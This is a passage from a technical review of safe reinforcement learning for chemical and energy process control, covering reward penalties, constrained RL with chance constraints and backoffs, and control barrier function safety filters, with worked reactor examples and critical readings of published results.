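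The ordinary reward also affects the penalty threshold. Massiani and colleagues computed exact solutions for a simplified satellite that fails by crashing or by drifting out of radio range. When the reward was 1 for being near the target altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward while passing through the target zone on its way to failure. When the reward required the satellite to be at rest there, any positive penalty was enough. A production reward has the same weakness as the first reward, because a runaway reactor converts nearly all of its feed.

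This result applies to limits that the process must never break. When some risk is acceptable, a fixed penalty is a poor way to set how much. Massiani and colleagues give an example with one safe action and one risky action, where the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. The optimal policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same return, so training has no signal that favours the 10% policy.

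Disturbances also weaken the guarantee. Massiani and colleagues expect the guarantee to hold under disturbances if some set of states remains safe under every possible disturbance, but they did not prove this. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) notes a similar gap in a predictive controller that can penalise violations of a concentration limit. The controller applies these penalties to predictions that leave out disturbances, so they do not guarantee that the disturbed plant will obey the limit.

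### Why training can miss the optimum

Even in a deterministic process, the guarantee covers only the exact optimum, which a training program rarely finds. Massiani and colleagues point out that their analysis does not hold for neural networks. In an exact solution, a huge penalty lowers the values of doomed states without affecting those of safe states. A neural network uses the same parameters to estimate both, so a large penalty can also lower its estimates for nearby safe states, or the network can smooth over the boundary and overestimate the values of doomed ones.

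Large weights also make learning harder. A few heavily penalised steps can dominate the policy update, and *CSPO* warns that this makes the updates noisier and the policy over-cautious. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) explains that the return is low at the start of training and grows as the policy improves, so a weight that suits the finished policy may overwhelm the reward early on. The policy may then learn only to avoid the penalty and get stuck there.

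Experiments on robots show that the useful range of penalty weights can be narrow. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot with several fixed weights. With a weight of 1, the policies collected reward but broke the constraint heavily, and with a weight of 5, they never learned to earn any reward. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied one weight across several tasks. At a tenth of the original weight, the policies for two versions of a pole-balancing task broke the limits in 26% and 56% of episodes. At ten times the original weight, pole balancing became safe, but the return on the drone tasks fell by 44–61%.

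A study of building heating separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of training. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) gave an MPC controller and two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, the same energy cost and the same penalty for leaving a comfortable temperature range. Each ran a heat pump in a detailed simulation of a house, with twelve penalty weights between 0.02 and 2. The study measured violations in kelvin-hours, so two hours at 1 K outside the range count as 2.

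At the lowest penalty weights, the best strategy was to leave the heating off and accept 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort because, as in the reactor example, the penalty was too small to change anything. At a weight of 2, MPC left 6.5 kelvin-hours of violation, while the SAC and DDPG policies averaged 13.1 and 14.3. Part of that difference arose because MPC had better forecasts and estimated temperatures that were not available to the policies. The learned policies also used slightly less energy.

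Liebeskind and colleagues then trained policies with a weight of 100. Violations fell to 3.8 kelvin-hours for SAC and 5.2 for DDPG, close to the 4.3 of an MPC controller with a weight high enough to act as a hard constraint. No controller could reach zero, since some episodes started outside the range. But the SAC policies used 35% more energy than the MPC controller, and the DDPG policies used 23% more.

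In most applications, engineers choose the weight by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of learned heating and cooling control, which found 68 different reward structures with weights chosen by trial and error. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) reports that choosing the weight is also difficult in process optimisation, where a large weight makes policies over-cautious and a small one leads them to ignore the constraints. Some algorithms adjust the weight during training, but this still usually controls only the average violation.

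### Learning a penalty by incurring it

The model-free algorithms in these studies have another weakness. The penalty is zero inside the limit, so the critic can learn where the limit is and how steep the penalty is beyond it only from steps on which the process broke the limit. It then needs more such steps to learn which earlier actions led to the violation.

Learning from limit violations in a simulator takes only computing time. On a real reactor, each violation is a hazardous event unless a safety filter blocks the action first. A common remedy is to start the penalty below the hazard limit, for example at 355 K instead of 360 K, so that the policy first incurs penalties in harmless states. However, the policy can still exceed both temperatures while it explores.

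A penalty also applies only during training. The finished policy is a fixed function from measurements to actions, and it does not calculate $g$ or check its next action against the limit. Any protection the penalty provided is now in the network's parameters, so it holds only where the network generalises.

### The PC-Gym reactor

Bloor and colleagues tried the penalty on the stirred tank in PC-Gym. They used DDPG to train two policies to follow setpoint changes in the concentration of A, one with the ordinary reward and one with a penalty for leaving the range $321 \le T \le 327$ K. They ran each policy 50 times. The policy without the penalty broke the temperature limits, mainly when it overshot a setpoint, while the policy with the penalty learned to stay within them.

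They set $\lambda$ to 1 to give equal weight to the limits and the setpoint, but whether it does depends on the units. The reward squares the concentration error after scaling it to the permitted range, which is 0.3 mol/L wide in PC-Gym's basic example. An error of 0.03 mol/L then lowers the reward by 0.01. If the penalty uses plain kelvins, a violation of 1 K lowers the reward by 1, a hundred times as much. If the penalty scales temperature to that example's 50 K range, the same violation lowers the reward by 0.02, only twice as much. Using $\lambda = 1$ for another reactor could therefore make training very strict or very lax.

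The reported violation probabilities are 0.0727 without the penalty, 0.0003 with it and 0 for the oracle, an MPC controller with a perfect model. Bloor and colleagues define the measure per episode, counting an episode as a violation if the temperature leaves the range at any point. Any share of 50 episodes must be a multiple of 0.02, so neither 0.0727 nor 0.0003 can be a share of those episodes.

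The figures 0.0727 and 0.0003 may be shares of time steps. Fifty episodes of 60 steps contain 3,000 steps, and 218/3,000 and 1/3,000 round to those figures. A separate evaluation over thousands of episodes could also have produced 0.0003. But if the figures are shares of time steps, the penalised policy broke a limit in one of 50 episodes, or 2%, and the true rate could be as high as 9% at the 95% confidence level. For a hazard limit, that is much worse than three violations in 10,000 episodes, which is what 0.0003 would mean as a share of episodes.

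The penalty clearly reduced violations, though the test was mild. In PC-Gym's basic example, the concentration setpoints range from 0.85 to 0.90 mol/L. With the textbook parameters, holding the concentration at 0.85 mol/L requires a reactor temperature of about 327 K, and 0.90 mol/L requires about 322 K. If the penalised policy had similar setpoints, it mostly had to avoid overshooting, and it gave up little reward by doing so. The reactor is also stable at these temperatures with constant coolant, unlike at 350 K, so a small violation would not have grown into a runaway.

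The policy's return still fell 0.016 short of the oracle's, which Bloor and colleagues take as a sign that the policy could operate less cautiously. The oracle's perfect record is not a realistic target, however, because the oracle was given the exact model and every future disturbance. Bloor and colleagues report violations only for the finished policies, so how often the penalised policy left the range during training is unknown.

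### A feed hotter than any in training

The temperature spike after the feed temperature jumped to 375 K occurred in a separate PC-Gym test of two other policies. Bloor and colleagues had trained one with SAC and the other with DDPG to hold the reactor at 340 K while the feed temperature changed for a third of each episode.

Neither policy had a temperature limit or a penalty in its reward, so the spike shows the harm that distribution shift can do but doesn't show whether a penalty would have failed. Both policies had also held the setpoint poorly within the training range. When the feed jumped to 363 K, each stayed noticeably off target throughout the episode, while the oracle had almost no error.

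The published code draws the random feed temperature once, when it sets up the simulation. Unless Bloor and colleagues repeated that setup for each episode, a policy would have trained on one feed temperature instead of the whole range.

Combining the two PC-Gym tests would show whether a penalty still reduces violations outside the training conditions. Researchers could train a policy with the penalty on feed temperatures between 330 K and 370 K, then raise the feed to 375 K and count violations. There is little reason to expect the penalty to help much at 375 K, since the critic would have no training data from near the limit with a feed that hot.

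### Offshore gas compression

Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) describe a more industrial test in *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression*. They built a simplified simulation of a real offshore platform that produces natural gas high in carbon dioxide. A membrane separates the gas into two streams. One set of compressors exports the treated gas, and others send carbon dioxide and surplus gas back underground. The compressors share pipes, so a change in one set disturbs the rest.

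The learned policy made small, bounded changes to five setpoints, one for the flow that bypasses the membrane and four for pressures. The existing proportional-integral (PI) controllers moved the valves. Torraca Neto and colleagues left those controllers unchanged, along with the safety interlocks and the protection against surge, a damaging reversal of flow in a compressor. A bad setpoint could therefore upset the plant, but the policy could not disable a trip.

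Compressing gas heats it, and excessive discharge temperatures can damage the equipment. The reward combined terms for pressures and flow with penalties for exceeding a temperature limit at each compression stage. The limits for the four carbon dioxide stages were 400, 440, 420 and 420 K, and these compressors had the largest penalty weight, 6, compared with 1 or 2 elsewhere. The penalty rose steeply only after a margin of 5 K. If that margin lies above the limit, as the description suggests, the reward was designed to penalize small violations only lightly. For a hazard limit, the margin should lie below the limit, so that the penalty rises steeply before the temperature reaches it.

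After training, Torraca Neto and colleagues tested the policy against a sudden increase of 20 kg/s in the gas flow. They compared it with PI control at fixed setpoints and with nonlinear MPC, which adjusted the same setpoints:

- The policy's total tracking error was about 54% lower than with fixed setpoints, and within about 5% of the MPC result.
- It moved the setpoints more smoothly than MPC and needed about one fifty-fifth of the computing time.
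- It exceeded temperature limits 80–90% more often than MPC, and the total size of its violations was about 40% greater.

Although its reward penalised high temperatures, the policy also produced more temperature violations than fixed setpoints did, and their total size was larger. The policy's faster response explains much of the difference. Its stronger corrections just after the disturbance improved tracking but overheated the gas, especially in the third carbon dioxide stage. Compared with MPC, the number of violations rose by more than their total size, so the average violation was about a quarter smaller.

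The MPC controller used the same objective as the policy, including the penalties, so the comparison was not between soft penalties and hard constraints. The MPC also broke the limits, but less often, even though it compared only 16 candidate sequences of actions at a time. As in the heating study, the same penalty led to more violations in a trained policy than in a controller that optimised its actions online.

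Discounting may have contributed. The training program used a discount factor of 0.99, and the simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 s. If the policy acted at every step, a penalty that arrived 30 seconds after a setpoint change counted for 5% of its size. The program also kept the version of the policy with the best average reward, so a version with fewer violations but worse tracking could have been discarded.

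All of these results come from one training run and one disturbance. In the heating study, the standard deviation of violations across training seeds was nearly half the average. Another seed could therefore have made the gap with MPC much smaller or larger.

The timing of the disturbance makes the result even harder to interpret. Each training episode lasted 300 seconds, but the test disturbance came at 400 seconds. Time is one of the policy's 28 inputs, so if the clock started at zero in every episode, its value at the disturbance was outside the training range. The extra violations could come from the penalty, from this shift or from both. Testing the same disturbance at 200 seconds, with several seeds, would help separate the two effects. Torraca Neto and colleagues blame the soft penalties and conclude that a real platform would need hard constraints or a shield that checks the policy's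 actions.

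## Constrained reinforcement learning: chance constraints in batch bioreactors

In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies how much violation is acceptable, and the training algorithm computes the size of the penalty, which an engineer using a reward penalty would have to guess.

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, with its violation cost $c$ and budget $d$. The best policy $\pi$ solves

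$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r_{k+1}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)\right] \le d$$

A process with several limits can have a separate cost and budget for each. In their survey, Bloor and colleagues discount the costs as well as the rewards. An undiscounted sum of costs makes more sense for a hazard limit, because a violation late in a batch does as much harm as an early one.

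### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Many algorithms for this problem fold the constraint into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $\lambda \ge 0$ the multiplier, which plays the part of the penalty weight. The training program alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to raise $\mathcal{L}$, then changes the multiplier according to how far the measured average cost $\bar{J}_c$ is from the budget:

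$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{J}_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose a batch reactor may spend an average of half a time step per batch above its temperature limit, so the budget is $d = 0.5$. The multiplier starts at 2 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.4. The program first trains the policy for a while on the reward $r - 2c$, as if 2 were a fixed penalty. It then runs 100 simulated batches, which average 3 steps above the limit. This exceeds the budget by 2.5, so the multiplier rises by $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1$, to 3, and the policy trains again under the heavier penalty. If the next 100 batches average 0.25 steps, the multiplier falls by 0.1, to 2.9. The rounds continue until the average settles near the budget.

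An adaptive multiplier does not always settle. In Massiani and colleagues' example, where the best permitted policy takes a risky action 10% of the time, the multiplier would drift back and forth across the threshold of 10 while the policy flipped between always and never taking the risk. In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) also object that adaptive multipliers are hard to justify in theory and, in practice, tend to run into numerical trouble when there are many limits and different ones matter at different times.

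The multiplier also rises only when the policy exceeds its budget, so the method needs violations to learn from.

### What an average permits

A policy can meet an average budget and still be dangerous, as the earlier example of one bad episode in sixty showed. Measuring violations in kelvins instead of time steps does not prevent this. A policy can meet an average budget of 0.5 K per batch if 99 batches stay within the limit and one peaks 50 K above it.

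Controllers that plan with average process behaviour have a similar problem. Suppose the temperature limit is 420 K, and small differences in feed and kinetics make the peak temperature vary between batches with a standard deviation of 3 K. A controller that uses only the average can set the mean peak at 420 K. If the peaks are normally distributed, half of all batches exceed the limit, and about one in 44 exceeds it by more than 6 K.

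A chance constraint limits the share of bad batches directly:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(g_j(x_t) \le 0 \text{ for every limit } j \text{ and every time } t\big) \ge 1 - \omega$$

This is a joint chance constraint, because a batch counts as bad if it breaks any limit at any time. In the example, with $\omega = 0.01$, the mean peak temperature must be 413 K, about 2.33 standard deviations below the limit. The 7 K margin is a backoff, $b$, and the controller works with the tightened limit $g + b \le 0$.

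In a real process, nobody knows the distribution of peak temperatures in advance, and it changes with the policy. It is therefore hard to find a backoff that is large enough without giving up more production than necessary.

### Predicting the worst violation still to come

*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) combines backoffs with Q-learning, which needs no separate policy network. The controller has only the critic, $Q$, and searches for the action with the highest estimated return.

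Pan and colleagues added one more network, $G_j$, for each limit. It estimates the highest value that $g_j$ will reach between now and the end of the batch, a quantity they call an oracle:

$$\hat{g}_{j,t} = \max_{t' \ge t}\; g_{j,t'}$$

The training data come from simulated batches. Suppose the temperature in one batch is 30 K below the limit, then 12 K below, then 4 K above and finally 8 K below. The values of $g$ are −30, −12, 4 and −8, so the network's training targets are 4, 4, 4 and −8. The first action gets a target of 4, although the reactor was still 30 K below the limit, because the violation came later in the batch. This matters for exothermic reactions, where too much feed now may overheat the reactor an hour later.

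At each step, the controller then solves

$$\max_u\; Q(x,u) \quad\text{subject to}\quad G_j(x,u) + b_j \le 0 \text{ for every } j$$

The controller chooses actions with an evolutionary search, which tries many candidates, keeps the best and varies them. The search subtracts a very large amount from the score of any candidate that breaks a tightened limit. Unlike a policy trained with a penalty, this controller therefore checks its actions against the limits while it runs. But the check relies on a learned estimate, and if every candidate fails, the search still returns one of them.

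The oracle accounts for the worst moment within a batch but not for variation between batches. Two batches that start from the same state and action can peak at different temperatures because their kinetics differ, and a network fitted to both learns a value between the two peaks. A controller that runs with this estimate at the limit will often exceed the limit, so the backoff has to cover the difference between the estimated and actual peaks.

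### Tuning the backoffs by simulation

Once the networks are trained, the program runs 1,000 simulated batches with a trial backoff and counts the share $\hat{F}(b)$ that stay within the limit. It then looks for the backoff at which this share equals the target:

$$\hat{F}(b) - (1-\omega) = 0$$

Pan and colleagues solved this equation with Broyden's method, a root-finding procedure that estimates the slope from earlier trials. With a single backoff, this means drawing a straight line through the last two results. In the 420 K example, 50% of batches stay within the limit without a backoff, and about 95% do with a backoff of 5 K. The line through these two points reaches 99% at 5.4 K, but new simulations at 5.4 K give only 96.5% because the curve flattens near 100%. The next line reaches 99% at 6.3 K, where the simulated result is 98.2%, and further rounds approach 7 K.

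Here the backoff only shifts the peak temperature. On a real controller, it changes the actions, which changes the spread of temperatures, so each trial needs new simulations.

### A bioreactor and an exothermic reactor

The first test process was a simulated bioreactor in which the cyanobacterium *Arthrospira platensis* makes phycocyanin, a natural colouring. The controller set the light intensity and the nitrate feed every 20 hours for 240 hours, and its reward was the final product concentration. Nitrate had to stay below 800 mg/L, and the ratio of product to biomass below 11 mg/g. Neither constraint is a hazard limit like those a HAZOP team would set for a reactor temperature.

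The target was for 99% of batches to stay within the limits. Without backoffs, 82% of the test batches broke at least one limit. With backoffs, 1% did, and the product concentration fell only from 0.169 to 0.166. The test used 400 simulated batches, so about four failed, and the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

The second process, a semi-batch reactor, is more relevant to hazard limits because its contents had to stay below 420 K for safety. Their volume also had to stay below 800 litres. In the reactor, reactant A turns into B and gives off heat, and B then turns into the product C and absorbs heat. Every 24 minutes for four hours, the controller set the feed of A and the temperature of the cooling jacket.

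Pan and colleagues lowered the target to 90% here because the limits were harder to meet. Backoffs cut the share of batches that broke a limit from 44% to 9%, and all of the remaining violations were of the temperature limit. A plant that ran these batches around the clock would still exceed its safety temperature about once every two days. The backoffs also reduced the amount of product by 22%, from 680 to 532, and a 99% target would presumably have reduced it further.

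Pan and colleagues' formulation also applies the limits only at the sampling times, which are up to 24 minutes apart. A temperature peak between two samples would not count as a violation.

Pan and colleagues support reinforcement learning by comparing their controller with nonlinear MPC, which broke a limit in 53% of bioreactor batches and 66% of exothermic batches. But the MPC used nominal parameters and no backoffs, although backoffs come from research on MPC under uncertainty. A fairer comparison is between MPC and the learned controller without backoffs, which broke limits more often than MPC in the bioreactor and less often in the exothermic reactor. Most of the safety gain came from the backoffs, which MPC could also have used.

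### Two related methods

Petsagkourakis and colleagues used backoffs to tighten the limits for a policy network that outputs the mean and spread of each action. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a batch broke the tightened limits, so the finished policy doesn't have to search for an action at each step.

Their backoffs vary over the batch and are larger at time steps where the batches differ more. For each limit and time step, the program measures the gap between the average value of $g$ and a high percentile of it, then scales all the gaps for that limit by the same factor. It tunes these factors by Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a statistical model fitted to the earlier ones, and it retrains the policy for every trial.

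If 990 out of 1,000 simulated batches stay within the limits, the true rate may well be below 99% because of sampling error. The program therefore calculates a lower bound on the true rate that holds with 99% confidence, and tunes the backoffs until this bound reaches the target. For a 99% target, no more than two of the 1,000 batches may break a limit.

This calculation is sound for a single policy tested once. However, tuning can involve testing up to 13 policies, and if all 13 were just short of the target, there would be a 12% chance that at least one passed. A final check on fresh simulations would remove this problem.

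The tests used the same bioreactor, once with known equations and once with a model fitted to data:

| Study and process | Permitted violation rate | Without backoffs | With backoffs | Change in product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, bioreactor | 1% | 82% | 1% | −1.8% |
| Pan and colleagues, exothermic reactor | 10% | 44% | 9% | −22% |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, known equations | 1% | 49% | 0% | −2.4% |
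| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, model from data | 5% | 76% | 3% | −11% |

The data for the last row came from only eight batches, or 96 time steps, with randomly varied actions. To these data, Petsagkourakis and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The product loss was more than four times as large as with known equations, even though the target was looser.

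*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) makes more use of that uncertainty. Mowbray and colleagues point out that researchers often test a policy on the same model used to train it, which treats the model as a perfect description of the plant. Training makes this problem worse, because a policy that maximises reward will exploit any model error that increases it.

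Their method uses the Gaussian process's uncertainty in two ways. It sets the backoffs from that uncertainty, so the margin is wider where the model is unsure, and it reduces the reward in regions with little data, so the policy learns to stay where the model is reliable. They tested the policy on a separate process that stood in for the plant, and report that it met the joint chance constraint despite the mismatch between that process and the model. The stand-in was also a simulation, but it is a better test than the training model.

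### What "guaranteed with high probability" covers

Pan et al. and Petsagkourakis et al. both describe their methods as guaranteeing joint chance constraints with high probability. They established this for simulated batches, not for a real plant.

In *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, the conference version of the bioreactor study, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues tuned the backoff for each limit separately for simplicity. The term "joint" therefore needs a qualification, because if two limits each hold in 99% of batches, at least one can be violated in up to 2%.

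The probability also depends on which disturbances the simulator includes. In the bioreactor, the starting concentrations and three kinetic parameters varied from batch to batch. Pan and colleagues set the variance of each kinetic parameter to 10% of its mean. This makes the standard deviation only 2.4% of the mean for one parameter (mean 178.9, variance 17.89, standard deviation 4.2) and about 1.5% for the other two. Petsagkourakis and colleagues appear to use the same spread, which they describe as 10% uncertainty. If a plant's kinetics differed from the model by 10%, backoffs tuned on the narrower spread could be far too small.

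In the exothermic reactor, only three parameters varied, and every batch started from the same state. None of the batches behind the 9% violation rate had an equipment failure, such as a failed coolant pump, a stuck feed valve or a wrong thermometer reading. HAZOP teams spend much of their time on such failures. An engineer could add them to the simulator but would have to estimate how often each one happens, and the resulting guarantee would be no better than those estimates.

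The assumed distributions matter more as the target gets stricter. Showing that fewer than one batch in 10,000 breaks a limit requires about 30,000 simulated batches without a violation, which may take little computing time. But events that rare depend on the extremes of those distributions, where plant data are scarcest.

The guarantee also covers only the finished policy, not its training. In the bioreactor study, almost every action was random at first. Pan and colleagues also started with negative backoffs, which loosened the limits. The nitrate limit began at 1,300 mg/L, which was 500 mg/L too high, and tightened gradually over 2,000 rounds of 100 batches each. At ten days a batch, this training would have taken about 5,500 years on a real bioreactor, but all 200,000 batches were simulated, so the random actions and loosened limits did no harm.

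Pan and colleagues also propose moving the policy from simulation to the plant and continuing to train it there, so that it can correct for errors in the model. However, they tuned the backoffs for one particular policy, and each later update changes that policy. The program could retune the backoffs after every update, but only on the simulator whose errors were the reason for training on the plant. The method has no guarantee for this phase, and random exploration on the plant would need separate protection.

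### What has followed

These three methods date from 2020 and 2021. Since then, according to Bloor and colleagues, researchers have moved toward building constraint models and optimisation into the controller itself. For example, Burtea and Tsay handle known limits in Q-learning by solving an exact constrained optimisation over the critic network at every step, instead of running an evolutionary search. Other researchers use control barrier functions, invariant sets and Lyapunov functions, which can give guarantees for every time step rather than for a share of batches.

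Another line of work deals with how bad the worst cases are. A chance constraint treats a batch that exceeds its limit by 1 K the same as one that exceeds it by 100 K. Conditional value at risk distinguishes between them because it is the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Bloor and colleagues cite supply chain studies in which a constraint on this measure greatly reduced the largest losses, often with a small drop in average profit. This measure, applied to peak temperature, would suit a reactor better than a plain average.

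### A learned multiplier on a nuclear plant

Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, found a way to express a chance constraint as an ordinary cost budget. An episode that breaks a limit contains at least one step in violation. The share of such episodes therefore cannot exceed the average number of violating steps per episode:

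$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at least one violation}) \le \sum_t \mathbb{P}(\text{violation at } t) = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violating steps}]$$

With a budget of an average of 0.01 violating steps per episode, at most 1% of episodes can break the limit. This budget is conservative because violations tend to last more than one step. If each violation lasts ten steps, at most one episode in 1,000 can break the limit.

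They applied this to a simulated 320 MW reactor cooled by molten salt, whose output had to follow changes in electricity demand. The policy chose the power setpoint, and PID controllers handled the remaining control. Two temperatures in the secondary circuit had to stay within limits, mainly to prevent wear from repeated heating and cooling. The multipliers started at zero, changed more slowly than the policy and could only increase, which prevented the back-and-forth described earlier. At the start of training, the policy followed demand without accounting for the limits.

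Over 30 test episodes, the policy with learned multipliers violated the constraints 0.15% of the time. Sun and colleagues also trained policies with fixed multipliers. These violated the constraints 37% of the time with a multiplier of 0.1, 9% with 0.2, and between 0.33% and 0.49% with values from 0.3 to 0.5. Learning the multiplier removed the need to search for a good value and did somewhat better than the best fixed one.

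It did not guarantee that the chance constraint would hold. Each test episode had 2,250 steps, so a 0.15% violation rate means an average of 3.4 violating steps per episode. The inequality gives a useful bound on the share of safe episodes only if that average is well below 1. The violations may all have occurred in one or two episodes, but the budget that was supposed to guarantee safety was not met.

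The policy also had trouble on a more accurate simulator. This full simulator takes days to compute one change in power, so Sun and colleagues trained the policy on a fast approximation. They then ran it on the full simulator and capped how much it could change the setpoint at each step. The policy followed the demand well until one of the temperatures approached its limit. Then its actions began to oscillate, and other parts of the plant became unstable. Sun and colleagues suspect that the approximation was at fault, because they had fitted it only to smooth changes in power. A model fitted to smooth operation is most likely to be wrong near a limit, where a policy makes its sharpest corrections.

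### Eight algorithms on planning problems

In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight constrained reinforcement learning algorithms on industrial planning problems, several of them from chemical plants. They counted an algorithm as feasible on a problem if its average cost per episode was at most 25. The costs measure different things in different problems, such as exceeded storage limits, unavailable equipment and unmet demand.

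No algorithm satisfied the constraints on any of four chemical problems. The lowest constraint cost was 71 on each of two batch-scheduling problems, 180 on a blending problem and 11,748 on production planning for an air separation plant. In the blending problem, most policies earned almost nothing and still broke the limits, and the most profitable policy had a constraint cost of about 33,600.

The algorithms did better on other test cases. The best one, which combined a learned multiplier with a cap on how far each update can change the policy, was feasible on five of the eight main test cases, including compressor maintenance at an air separation plant. Three algorithms that reuse old training data were feasible on only one or two. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that data from earlier policies give a misleading estimate of the current policy's cost. For several algorithms, costs after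 training also differed widely from those at the end of training, so a training curve that looks safe is weak evidence that the trained policy will be safe.

Scheduling involves yes-or-no decisions, and a tiny change in an action can make a whole plan infeasible. Ramanujam and colleagues blame such jumps for noisy multipliers and unstable training. Changing a coolant temperature has smoother effects, so the same algorithms may do better on a stirred tank.

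All four chemical problems were deterministic, so uncertainty cannot explain the failures. Conventional optimisation software can solve such problems to the global optimum while strictly enforcing every constraint.

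## Control barrier functions and invariant sets: a reactor with limited cooling

Penalties and constrained training shape the policy and then rely on what it has learned. A safety filter instead checks each proposed action while the process is running. A filter based on a control barrier function $h$ limits how fast $h$ may fall, so that $h$ stays non-negative.

### Deriving the filter

For a reactor with a maximum temperature, the obvious choice of $h$ is the distance to the limit:

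$$h = T_{max} - T$$

The filter allows the reactor to warm, but only at a rate that shrinks as the limit gets closer:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} \le \alpha\,(T_{max} - T)$$

The engineer chooses the constant $\alpha$. If it is 1 per minute, a reactor 10 K below the limit may warm at up to 10 K a minute, and a reactor at the limit must not warm. The gap can then shrink no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never reaches zero.

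The temperature balance gives $dT/dt$ in terms of the coolant temperature $T_c$. Substituting it and solving for $T_c$ gives

$$T_c \le T + \frac{V\rho C_p}{UA}\left[\alpha\,(T_{max}-T) - \frac{q\,(T_f-T)}{V} - \frac{(-\Delta H_R)\,v}{\rho C_p}\right]$$

The bracket contains the permitted rate of warming, minus the warming from the feed and the reaction. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the bound from the STPA example, which allowed no warming. The filter recalculates the right-hand side at every step. If the policy proposes coolant warmer than the bound, the filter uses the bound instead. With several actions, it would choose the permitted combination closest to the proposal, usually by solving a small optimisation problem.

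### Two proposals on the PC-Gym reactor

In PC-Gym, Bloor and colleagues let the coolant range from 295 K to 302 K and set the upper temperature limit at 327 K. With the textbook parameters and $\alpha = 1$ per minute, the bound is

$$T_c \le T + 0.478\,\big[(327-T) - (350-T) - 209\,v\big]$$

Suppose the reactor is at 325 K with 0.87 mol/L of A. The feed would warm it by 25 K a minute and the reaction by another 26.6 K, but the filter permits a net rise of only 2 K a minute. The coolant can therefore be no warmer than 301.3 K.

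If the policy outputs a coolant temperature of 300 K, the reactor cools by 0.7 K a minute and the filter does not change the action. At 302 K, the reactor would warm by 3.5 K a minute, so the filter lowers the coolant temperature to 301.3 K. PC-Gym's lower limit of 321 K gives a second bound in the same way, so the coolant must stay between 298.4 K and 301.3 K.

This filter always has an action available at the limit, provided the feed stays at 350 K. Even if none of the A in the tank had reacted, coolant at 295 K, the coldest available, could hold the reactor at 327 K. With the feed at 375 K, as in the PC-Gym disturbance test, the reactor would keep warming by about 12 K a minute even with the coldest coolant.

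### When no coolant is cold enough

The same problem occurs without any disturbance when the reactor runs hotter. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) studies the textbook reactor around its unstable operating point. The reactor temperature must stay between 345 K and 355 K, and the coolant temperature can range from 285 K to 315 K.

At 350 K with half of A unreacted, the filter allows coolant up to 302 K. With three quarters of A unreacted, the bound falls to 277 K, but the plant can't supply coolant colder than 285 K. Even with full cooling, the reactor is still warming by 21 K a minute, and it passes 355 K after about 11 seconds.

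Changing $\alpha$ does not help. With $\alpha = 5$ per minute, the bound at that state rises to 287 K, so the filter would find an acceptable action there. The reactor would still pass 355 K, because the larger $\alpha$ only delays the point at which the filter needs more cooling than is available.

So $T_{max} - T$ is not a valid control barrier function for this reactor. A valid one requires that at every state in the safe set, some available action satisfies the rate condition. For this reactor, the safe set must depend on concentration as well as temperature. At 355 K, coolant at 285 K can stop the temperature from rising only if the concentration of A is below about 0.51 mol/L. At lower temperatures, the reactor can safely contain more A.

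### Jackets, sampling and errors in the model

The derivation also assumes that the policy sets the coolant temperature directly. On many reactors, the policy sets a valve position or a supply temperature, and the jacket temperature follows with a delay. If the jacket is at 300 K with a time constant of 30 seconds and the coldest supply is 285 K, the jacket takes 33 seconds to reach 290 K. A filter that commands 290 K only when the reactor needs it therefore delivers that cooling about half a minute too late.

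In mathematical terms, the action no longer appears in $dT/dt$. It affects the jacket temperature, which then affects the reactor. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe the usual remedy, which is a chain of conditions. The unused part of the permitted warming rate becomes a barrier function of its own:

$$\varphi = \alpha\,(T_{max}-T) - \frac{dT}{dt} \ge 0, \qquad \frac{d\varphi}{dt} \ge -\beta\,\varphi$$

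Here $\beta$ is another positive constant. The action appears in $d\varphi/dt$, so the filter can solve for it. The safe set is smaller, however, because the reactor must also start with $\varphi \ge 0$. When $\alpha = 1$, a reactor 5 K below its limit that is already warming by 20 K a minute is outside this set.

Sampling also weakens the guarantee, because the proof assumes that the filter corrects the coolant continuously. If the limit is 360 K, $\alpha = 1$, and the reactor is at 350 K with half of A unreacted, the filter permits coolant at 304.8 K, which initially warms the reactor by 10 K a minute. But the reactor is unstable there, so the warming accelerates. If the coolant temperature stays constant for PC-Gym's 25-second interval, the reactor passes 360 K before the next action and ends at about 363 K. With a 6-second interval, the reactor warms by only 1.2 K before the filter recalculates.

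*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of error disappears as the sampling interval shrinks, and gives 0.01 seconds or less as typical for robot simulators. For slower sampling, the filter can predict the state at the next step and limit how much closer the reactor gets to the hazard limit by then, but it still does not check the state between samples.

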